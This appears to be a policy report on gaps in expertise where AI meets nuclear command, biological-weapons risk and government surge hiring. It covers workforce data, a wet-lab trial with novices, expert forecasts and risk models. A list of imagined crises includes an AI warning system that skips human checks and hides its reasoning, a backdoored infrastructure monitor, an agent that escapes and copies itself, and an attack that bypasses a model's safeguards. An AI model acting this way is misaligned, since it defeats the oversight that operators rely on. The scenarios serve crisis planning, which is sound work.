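New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the two governments were not negotiating a successor. Under the treaty, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Spencer Gross argues that such treaties trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats, and that their skills have no obvious peacetime substitute.

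Gross gives no figures for how many inspectors there were or where they have gone. But if he is right, the loss began well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. An official who joined an inspection team in early 2020 may never have carried out an inspection.

Not all of these skills would transfer to AI. Herbert Lin, a physicist at Stanford University who works on security and technology, points out that satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software inside a building. Inspectors could visit the building and still not know what a computer does, because its owner can disguise the code. He concludes that nobody could verify a ban on AI in nuclear command. Former inspectors would be more useful for projects that use AI to help verify limits on weapons. They know what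 cheating might look like and how much access a suspicious government will accept, which AI developers are unlikely to know.

### Guards, engineers and officials

*Securing the Future* (McAllister, 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed recent workforce study. It examines the people who protect American nuclear weapons, materials and power plants, and draws on 17 interviews, a roundtable with 12 participants, and government and industry reports. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, paid for the study.

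About 62,000 people work for the NNSA and its laboratories, plants and sites, nearly all of them as contractors. About 18% could retire now, and more than half have spent less than five years at their present location. Many parts of the nuclear workforce have too few mid-career staff, though they have plenty of beginners and people near retirement. A 2020 study by the agency found that it would need 2,369 federal staff by 2026, but its budget request for that year was for 2,003, about 15% fewer.

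The five-year figure measures time at one location rather than time in the profession, and most of the 62,000 have nothing to do with nuclear policy or early warning. In the armed forces, the Navy had filled 95% of its posts in the branch that guards its nuclear weapons by January 2026, and Air Force officials estimated a similar level for nuclear security. But they told Christina McAllister that they lacked mid-level officers with specialised experience.

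The shortage of middle-aged staff probably matters most for AI. Beginners may know the models but have little influence over procedures, and people about to retire, who know the procedures, have little reason to learn a new field. McAllister's interviewees and roundtable participants expected security staff to need much more knowledge of sensors, networks and data, and said cybersecurity specialists were already scarce and expensive. She doesn't measure how many current staff understand AI.

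### Monterey

The Middlebury Institute in Monterey is one of the best-known places to train for a career in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 2025, the trustees of its parent college voted to end all its in-person degree programmes. *What will it mean to close the Institute?*, an article in the college's student newspaper, The Middlebury Campus, describes years of deficits. The institute had about 750 students in 2011 and fewer than 500 by the time of the vote, and about 130 staff were due to lose their jobs. Jeff Knopf, who chairs the nonproliferation programme, said his introductory courses once filled 50 seats but now filled about two-thirds of them.

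The degree will continue under a new owner. Soka University of America, a private university in southern California, has bought the campus, according to World Tribune's *SUA Greatly Expands Graduate Programs* (2026). Soka's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* lists the MA in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies among the degrees new students can start in fall 2027. Middlebury's *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies* lists spring 2026 as Middlebury's last intake, which leaves about a year and a half between intakes.

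The sale also separates the degree from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Middlebury is keeping. Students have worked there as paid research assistants, which was much of the degree's appeal. The centre is keeping an office in Monterey, so it could continue to cooperate with the degree programme. The supply of specialists probably depends more on whether that happens and how many of the professors stay than on who owns the buildings.

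### Secrecy

Even someone who understands both AI and nuclear weapons may not be allowed to see the systems. An American official or contractor can read classified information only with a security clearance, which can take many months to get, and a need to know that particular information. Foreign citizens can't normally get a clearance, which excludes a large share of the AI researchers who work in the United States. McAllister lists clearances among the obstacles to recruiting for the weapons laboratories and plants.

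Lin writes that the public doesn't know how any particular country uses AI for specific purposes in nuclear command. Mineiro told the CSIS audience that the United States already uses AI in missile warning and processing sensor data, but such general statements don't include error rates. A university researcher can therefore explain how classifiers fail in general but can't say whether the Air Force's classifier fails that way.

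Secrecy also makes testing harder. FAS expects many nuclear uses of AI to run on computers that are specialised, classified or "air-gapped" (not connected to outside networks). Developers can't monitor or correct a model there as easily as they can a commercial product. Officers who notice a strange error may have no lawful way to describe it to the company that built the model. AI companies may also not want to share secrets such as their training data and the details of their models with the government.

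Some of this secrecy is necessary. An enemy who knew how to trigger or suppress an alarm could exploit it, and few people would want the president's attack options published. Companies and the government can sometimes work together despite the secrecy, as Anthropic and the NNSA have done. FAS proposes regular channels between companies, laboratories, operators and outside experts, with joint tests and incident reports. Evaluators with security clearances could also publish their methods while keeping the results secret, so that outsiders could at least judge whether the tests made sense.

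### The case that the danger is overstated

Lin thinks the public discussion is too gloomy. Nobody has seriously proposed that a computer should decide to launch nuclear weapons, he argues, and at the other extreme nobody minds if an officer's word processor completes a sentence. The uses worth arguing about lie in between, and he offers six signs that one of them is less risky:

- Mistakes would do little damage.
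- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Someone can stop the worst consequences if it fails.

Lin doesn't combine these signs into a score, because they measure different things, but a use with more of them is more likely to make sense. Predicting when a part will wear out has most of them. The early-warning classifier has few, because mistakes could be catastrophic, there is little time for review, and there are no data from a real nuclear attack. Lin's own test therefore justifies some of the pessimism.

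Lin's argument works best as a reply to people who oppose all use of AI. It is a weaker reason not to worry about expertise, because an official needs knowledge of both AI and nuclear weapons to apply the list. An AI specialist can tell whether the test data contain a clear right answer, and a nuclear specialist can tell whether the rest of the system would still work. Lin seems to accept this, since he concludes that perhaps the most important task is for policymakers to understand particular uses better.

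In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) goes further and argues that AI advice could make a nuclear crisis safer. Christopher Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, wants people to compare AI with the present system, not with an ideal one. A president who hears of an attack has a few minutes and, in Ford's understanding, a fairly limited menu of prepared options. AI might help the president spare certain targets or estimate how many civilians each option would kill. Experienced advisers would probably do better if they had several days, but the president won't have that much time.

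This is a good argument against banning all decision aids, but it is weak where it assumes that the tool is well designed. Ford describes how operators under pressure can start to approve whatever the machine suggests, and a president with six minutes to decide would be under even more pressure. It is right to compare decision aids with the present system, but the details of that system are secret, as Ford acknowledges.

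He also sees some logic in letting AI choose and attack targets once an all-out nuclear war has begun, to limit the war by quickly destroying the enemy's remaining weapons. But someone must first be sure that such a war has begun. If the warning was false, the AI's attack would start one.

Ford worries more about conventional war between nuclear powers. Their leaders have to fight effectively while avoiding nuclear escalation, and the two aims can conflict. An AI system trained to win the conventional battle might recommend bombing a command post that also controls nuclear missiles. The enemy might then fear losing its nuclear weapons and use them first. Ford doubts that anyone can train AI to manage this risk, because so much depends on what the other side's leaders feel and believe.

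If he is right, the expertise gap extends well beyond nuclear command. The developers of ordinary targeting software and the officers who use it would need to know which targets have a nuclear role, but many of them have presumably never worked with nuclear weapons. A ban on AI in launch decisions, which nearly all of IST's respondents supported, wouldn't affect this software.

### People, access or communication?

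The remedy depends on why expertise is lacking. If the two professions misunderstand each other, regular meetings might be enough. If secrecy is the obstacle, the government has to give more people security clearances and share more data. If too few people know both subjects, someone has to pay to train and employ them.

Communication is probably the easiest of these to fix. The AI specialist and the nuclear specialist in the early-warning example could explain their main points to each other in an afternoon. That would allow them to give general advice, but to find out whether two real systems make the same mistakes, the AI specialist needs the systems' data, which requires a security clearance. Access is therefore likely to be the first obstacle for the most dangerous uses.

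There is less evidence that people who could learn both subjects are scarce. More than 100 people applied for 26 places on the course that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs with its Carnegie grant, according to the institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). Together with the nearly 500 applications to the joint fund, this suggests that paid positions are scarcer than interested people. But applications are weak evidence of ability, and perhaps few of the joint fund's applicants knew much about AI.

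The number of people needed depends on how widely the armed forces use AI. Mineiro said that more than 200 Pentagon programmes make up NC3. If a quarter of them adopted AI in ways that needed close testing, and each needed two evaluators who understood both fields, the Pentagon would need about 100 such people with the right clearances. This is a rough guess, which the Pentagon could greatly improve by counting the evaluators it already has.

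## Where is expertise on AI and biological threats lacking?

Many people understand viruses or AI models, but few can say how a model's score on a biology test changes the chance of an attack. Specialists have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test. Other forecasters then expected such models to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did.

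### Five kinds of knowledge

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model answers virology questions better than virologists do. An official who wants to know how much this matters needs several kinds of knowledge:

- Laboratory biology: which steps defeat a beginner, and whether advice would help with them.
- The history of weapons programmes: why governments with money and scientists so often failed.
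- AI evaluation: what the test measures, and whether the model would do as well with an ordinary user's clumsy questions.
- Intelligence on intent: who wants such a weapon and is trying to get one.
- Public health: whether doctors would notice an outbreak early and could contain it.

Scientists are probably least able to judge intent. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". It had no nuclear weapons, so an analyst who believed him would have overestimated the group's ability. But *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) also describes a Saudi cleric's 2003 ruling that gave religious approval to using such weapons on large numbers of American civilians. An analyst who looked only at technical ability would have missed al-Qaeda's wish to use them.

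In the United States, different departments hold different parts of this knowledge. The health department leads the response to pandemics, the Defense Department handles biological weapons, and the Agriculture Department protects crops and livestock. According to War on the Rocks, no single body combines their work into one strategy.

### Why weapons programmes struggled

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has studied why biological weapons are so hard to make. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) drew on the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that a government can gather the right information and experts and still fail. Her book of the same title (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) found that programmes were slow and expensive, and rarely met expectations however much a government spent. Scholars who discussed the book in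 ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3* particularly praised her interviews with people who had worked in the programmes.

The main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey. When the Soviet Union assigned production of its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan, the staff received extensive protocols and samples but couldn't make it. Scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon had to come and work beside them. The plant then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to its own equipment and conditions. The staff took five years to produce the weapon, and their version differed from the original.

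In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains that some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not know which of their habits matter. Some belongs to a team and largely disappears when the team breaks up. An institution also has its own ways of organising work, which can help people learn from each other or stop them. Secret programmes tend to be bad at helping people learn, because the precautions that hide them from outsiders also get in the way.

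She doubts that AI changes much, because a model only provides instructions and a beginner can't tell which of them are wrong. She also thinks analysts focus too much on designing a biological agent and neglect the later stages, each of which needs different skills and can make the whole effort fail. She recommends export controls and on-site inspections. The threat of an inspection alone has led past programmes to stop work or destroy material.

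*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, argues that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its cases, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive, shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill. But chemistry and virology require different skills, and failed attempts by amateurs are seldom studied.

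AI probably weakens some of these barriers more than others. A model can comment on a photograph of a failed experiment, which replaces a little of what a supervisor does. Automated laboratories, which Vogel includes among current concerns in *AI and bio threat assessments*, might eventually do some of the handwork. Neither gives a secretive group the habits of a good research team. But most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from programmes that produced weapons on an industrial scale, so it applies better to states than to someone acting alone.

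### A virology exam

Virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which are about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Of these questions, 172 require looking at images. The experts left out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack.

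Virologists took the same test, each on questions from their own area. *AI and biological risk* reports that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of them by April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that the best models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people whose experiments have failed.

### A trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

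All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI before random assignment. The researchers then set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Three of the five tasks were the core of the work, and four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

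The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller, still useful one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Why the two results don't conflict

The models available to the participants included o3, which had beaten the virologists. It could supply the knowledge, but the participants had to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and then carry out the work by hand. In the exam, experts had already written the questions in technical language, and the exam did not test whether a user could spot wrong answers or do the work.

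Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI seems to help beginners much more when they work only on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of digital tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

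However, part of the trial fits poorly with the tacit knowledge argument. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells with no teacher, although this is supposed to depend on hands-on practice and a trained eye. The models did worst on a task that required exact written information, often giving wrong details. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to how long the barrier will last.

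### What newer models add

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several AI companies were already releasing models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons.

Company assessments became more worrying in 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons but, with some uncertainty, that it could not yet replace the rare experts needed for new ones. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this higher threshold either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) agreed but doubted that such tests would give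 advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company handles the remaining risk by offering two versions of the same model. The general public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

These assessments cover newer models than Hong's trial did, but the company is judging its own product, and the work requires scarce specialists. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 depended on evaluations that require a lot of human labour. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last participant left the laboratory, so a trial on that schedule will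 usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

### What the forecasters got wrong

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

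Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Both the biologists and the superforecasters had misjudged the pace of AI.

The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%. They estimated that protecting models against misuse and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders would lower it to 0.4%.

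In a second survey, 77 forecasters predicted the main result of Hong's trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
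| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed. They expected nearly a third to succeed without AI, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it was to learn. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. With only 17 virologists, none of this is certain, but their poor overall accuracy doesn't show that they knew the least about AI's effect.

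Forecasters in the first survey expected the risk to rise to 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI had passed it by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecast for a similar disaster was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The comparison is rough because the second panel was different and included more generalists. Still, specialists seem to be poor at predicting how much a test result will worry them.

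### From a test score to a risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, offers a way to connect the two. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, was also a senior author of Hong's trial. (He is not Ludovic Righetti, the roboticist.) He considers one danger, an epidemic that an individual or a group of up to five people causes deliberately, and divides it into steps:

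Annual chance of an epidemic ≈ people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance that it spreads

The table gives his central estimates for the present, without further help from AI. The last row multiplies the four above it.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
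| Able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not caught or otherwise stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |

Together, the three groups produce about 0.008 attacks a year. Righetti gives each a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. The result is about 0.16% a year, close to the 0.15% from his computer simulations. (His tables label the third row as the share who would be stopped, but the totals only work if it is the share who would not.)

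Suppose a new model doubles its score on a virology test. The score isn't in the table, and it can raise the second row only if people lacked the kind of advice the test measures and can use it when they get it. If AI made everyone except the biologists 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, the annual risk would rise by about a tenth, from about 0.16% to 0.18%.

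One reason for the small change is that the biologists, by far the smallest group, account for roughly three-quarters of the present risk in this model. A trial with novices can't measure how much AI helps the biologists.

The risk grows much faster when AI weakens several barriers at once. In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helps them produce an attack plan that security experts rate as satisfactory. He also assumes that AI helps the biologists and that more people attempt attacks. The annual risk then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI raised only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year.

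A trial as small as Hong's might not detect when AI crosses the first of these thresholds. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, the researchers' own figures imply about a 30% chance that the trial would have missed the increase.

Righetti's 1.0% estimate has a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave a median estimate of 0.6%. His model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for producing a figure to quote. Some of the greatest uncertainty is about how many qualified biologists would ever try, which can't be learned by testing an AI model.

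### Are the tests aimed at the wrong attackers?

*The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), an article in TIME, objects to the attention this scenario receives. It begins with a 2023 White House briefing to which Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if properly assembled. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration evidently impressed officials, but it was weak evidence of what a beginner could do because Casagrande was already an expert.

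Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue that companies and their advisers now concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". States and organised terrorist groups get much less attention, as do chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. Each of these weapons involves different technical steps, so a model that scores poorly on a pandemic test might still help with a chemical attack. Hersman and Nelson complain that some companies publish results for pandemics but not for chemical or explosive attacks.

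They also think that a person who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be practicing for a biological one. They give no example, and the argument fits poorly with their point that the technical steps are so different, although some skills, such as avoiding detection, could carry over. They say little about radiological and nuclear weapons beyond listing them among the dangers that companies have promised to address.

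Righetti gives two reasons for the present focus on contagious diseases and lone attackers. Contagious diseases could kill far more people than most other weapons, and lone attackers are among the least capable today, so AI could add more to what they can do. He puts the average epidemic's death toll at 2.5 million, so a chemical attack that killed 1,000 people would have to be 2,500 times as likely to cause the same number of expected deaths.

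That is a strong reason to study pandemics first, but less of a reason to neglect other threats. The estimate of 2.5 million depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics, and governments also have to prepare for smaller attacks that are more likely. The companies can also afford to run chemical tests without dropping biological ones. Anthropic's higher threshold already covers novel chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

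Ignoring states is harder to justify. Governments have far more money than a lone attacker. Righetti cites cost estimates from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that range from $30 million for South Africa's biological programme to $35 billion for the Soviet one. States also employ trained scientists, who may get more out of AI than beginners do. Anthropic's June assessment was about well-resourced actors.

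On the other hand, states have more to lose. The War on the Rocks article notes that even the Soviet Union never used the weapons from its main programme, and attributes state restraint partly to disgust, international norms and the danger that a disease will spread back to the state that released it. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) examines whether scientific advances and strategic competition could overcome that restraint. Answering this question requires knowledge of foreign governments as well as biology.

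Lone attackers may also get more attention because they are easier to study. Researchers can run a randomised trial with 153 students, but evidence about defence ministries and terrorist organisations has to come from history and intelligence, and much of the intelligence is secret.

Hersman and Nelson describe a gap in knowledge much like the one over nuclear weapons. Companies lack classified information about who is seeking weapons, while governments don't fully understand the models and lack data on users who behave suspiciously. They want partnerships in which people with security clearances can see the information held by both sides. Righetti would probably accept much of this, since he calls his scenario one narrow pathway and says that the others need separate analysis.

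### A small circle

The same names keep appearing in this research. Righetti thanks more than 30 people for discussions and interviews, including Casagrande, Nelson and three of the leading authors on Hong's trial. He also thanks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Roger Brent, who disagree about tacit knowledge. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute helped with Righetti's survey of forecasts.

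It is healthy for opponents to talk to each other, but the trial, the forecasts, the risk model and the TIME article are not four independent sources. An official who finds that they agree on something should give that agreement a little less weight.

These sources show more about who takes part in the debate than about how large the workforce is. Of the 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but the institute had sought out such people, and its breakdown doesn't show how many also knew how to evaluate AI. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), drew on 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. In a separate collection of essays on how to discourage biological weapons, NTI said it wanted to "kick-start" better research and policy, and did not expect one collection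 to create a community of experts.

Some of the missing knowledge may be impossible to replace. The United States ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, and Russia officially ended the Soviet one in 1992. A scientist who was 35 in 1992 is now about 69. As the scientists from these programmes retire and die, much of their skill in making weapons will disappear, which is mostly a good thing. But they can also best explain to analysts why a programme with money, protocols and samples still failed.

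## Where could the missing experts come from?

Companies employ most of the people who understand frontier AI, governments hold the secrets about weapons, and most people would learn a second field at a university. None of the three has everything an expert needs, so the supply of experts depends heavily on how quickly people and information can move between them. By late 2026, Britain had built a large government team to test AI models, while the American equivalent was small and had no permanent head.

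### What each source can offer

| | Government staff | AI companies | Universities and independent institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement with the companies | Full, for their own models | Mostly the public versions |
| Access to secrets | Good, with a clearance and a need to know | Little, unless a government shares them | Little, except at research centres with cleared staff |
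| Pay for AI specialists | Low | High, often including shares | Usually well below companies |
| Independence | From companies, but not from politicians | Weak, because they judge their own products | Good, though donors and companies have some influence |
| Speed | Months to hire someone | Fast for their own work, slow to lend staff | Years for a degree, weeks for a short course |

Some institutions fit more than one category. RAND, for example, runs research centres that the US government funds. Their staff often already have security clearances, which makes them easier to call on in an emergency than university professors, who may not be American citizens.

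### Seven imagined crises

The most detailed plan for the American government dates from October 2025. O’Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, examine how the government could bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced the plan with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

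1. A company's model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public sources.
2. A military warning system raises threat levels without the two human checks it is supposed to wait for, and hides its reasoning.
3. A foreign state activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal switches on, in an AI system that protects infrastructure.
4. An American AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
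5. Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish it.
6. An attacker gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
7. A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

The third crisis shows what the specialists would do. Several regional power grids share an AI system that looks for cyberattacks. Operators notice small, unexplained changes in the flow of power, but the system reports no problems. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion it used to catch, and a foreign adversary has just invaded an American ally. The system may be hiding an attack, but if the operators turn it off, they lose their shared monitoring when they need it most. AI specialists would search for a backdoor, check whether other infrastructure has the same fault, and design a way for people to override the system without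 cutting the power.

O'Brien and colleagues sort the necessary specialists into eight groups and list which groups each crisis would need. Counting these lists shows which skills come up most often:

| Kind of specialist | Typical task in a crisis | Crises that need them |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Testing what a model can do and where it fails | 7 |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Working out why a model behaves as it does | 6 |
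| Multi-agent safety | Studying how several AI systems interact | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Tracking computing use, shutting systems down | 4 |
| Adversarial defence | Removing backdoors, protecting models from theft | 4 |
| Data integrity and forensics | Tracing corrupted or sensitive data | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking security against official standards | 1 |
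| Application security and abuse prevention | Blocking attempts to get round safeguards | 0 |

The zero looks like an oversight, because the sixth crisis begins when someone bypasses a model's safeguards. But the count supports the view that a government short of money should hire evaluators first.

The scenarios can't show how often such crises would happen or how many would need AI specialists, because AI security practitioners suggested them and the researchers kept only those in which such specialists would make a substantial difference. The three CBRN scenarios cover two biological dangers and one chemical one, but no nuclear or radiological weapon. The eight groups also leave out the biologists, chemists and nuclear officers who would work alongside the AI specialists, so a surge would supply only the AI half of the expertise needed. People with world-class knowledge of both AI and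 another relevant field are "exceedingly rare", according to the officials and experts interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI and its partners. Specialists in only one field would have no time during a crisis to learn each other's terminology.

### Why hiring takes months

American agencies already have ways to hire outsiders quickly, at least by government standards. Three look promising, but each has a serious flaw:

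- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow someone and share the cost with the employer, but the employer can't be a for-profit company.
- An agency can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, but they can't do work that its regular employees already do.
- "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work but no cost sharing, so a specialist may have to take a large pay cut.

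Each of these usually takes three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take six months to more than a year, and foreign citizens normally can't get one. Past drug use rules out or discourages other candidates. People who own shares in an AI company may have to sell them before advising the government about AI, even for a few weeks' work.

O’Brien and colleagues make six recommendations:

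| Recommendation | What it involves | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories | Each agency lists its AI security staff, their clearances and any second field | Proposal; in 2023 auditors found the Pentagon struggling to identify its AI workforce |
| National AI Reserve Corps | Specialists get clearances in advance, train together and leave their jobs when called | Still a proposal in May |
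| Contracts | Agencies keep experts on retainer and add crisis clauses to contracts | Contracts exist, but crisis retainers are mainly a proposal |
| Hiring powers | Congress or the personnel office creates a new route, or opens the 1970 Act to companies | Proposal |
| Clearances | More investigators, more interim clearances and consistent rules on drug use | Mostly a proposal |
| Capacity to hire | Agencies get recruiters who can judge AI skills | Partly tried, through central screening of technology staff |

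The Reserve Corps is the most ambitious of these recommendations. Its members would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Because they would do the slow paperwork in advance, the corps is also the only recommendation that could plausibly close most of the gap by itself.

The weakness of a reserve is that companies and the government would want the same people at the same time. If a company's model escaped or someone stole it, the company would need its best security staff itself. Those staff would know the model best, but they would have an interest in protecting their employer's reputation. Staff from a rival company would be more detached, but the first company might not want them to see its secrets. It would probably be best to recruit many of the reservists from research centres and universities, and to use the company's own staff as witnesses and technical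 guides while someone else leads the investigation.

### The FAS proposals

In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) treated government capacity as the foundation for all its other recommendations on AI and global security. It made five proposals:

- Testing: the government should expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main office for evaluating AI models, and perhaps add a federally funded research centre.
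- People: agencies need permanent technical staff as well as a reserve corps for emergencies.
- Links with companies: officials need trusted ways to get access to models and receive reports of incidents without exposing commercial or national secrets.
- Links with other governments: countries should share warnings and test results through both secret and open channels, and agree on common terms for dangerous capabilities.
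- Rules for the government's own use of AI: staff should use AI tools enough to learn their weaknesses, but not where AI is unsuitable.

Unlike a surge plan, the FAS proposals include permanent staff and contact with foreign governments. Permanent staff are needed because somebody in government has to recognise a crisis and tell the reservists what to do. Contact with foreign governments would be essential if an AI system were copying itself onto computers in several countries. FAS gives no staffing targets or costs for the five proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government would have to do to carry them out.

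### Half of a thousand engineers

The largest American hiring scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025. It recruits early-career engineers and data specialists for two years and aimed to hire 1,000 in its first group. It pays them $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), while an older programme for beginners paid its fellows in Washington a starting salary of $86,000.

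The higher pay partly answers the objection that governments can't compete on salary, but it didn't make hiring fast. Ten recruits had started work by May and about 60 by June. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put the number at about 500 in November. Officials blamed long onboarding procedures, and one complained about the rule giving veterans preference. Human resources staff were also unused to picking candidates from a central list.

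Five hundred is still a good result by past standards, since a similar effort under President Biden hired about 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But the Trump administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government before it started Tech Force, so the recruits replace about 2.5% of those who left. The recruits are mostly young generalists, and some will look for fraud in health insurance. Tech Force shows that central recruitment can bring in hundreds of people within a year, which helps with ordinary work but is much too slow for a crisis.

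Independence is a problem here too. About 40 companies help to train the recruits, and some lend managers, who can keep their deferred company pay while they work for the government. This avoids the pay gap but has worried ethics experts, because a manager may have a financial interest in decisions that affect the company.

### The American testing centre

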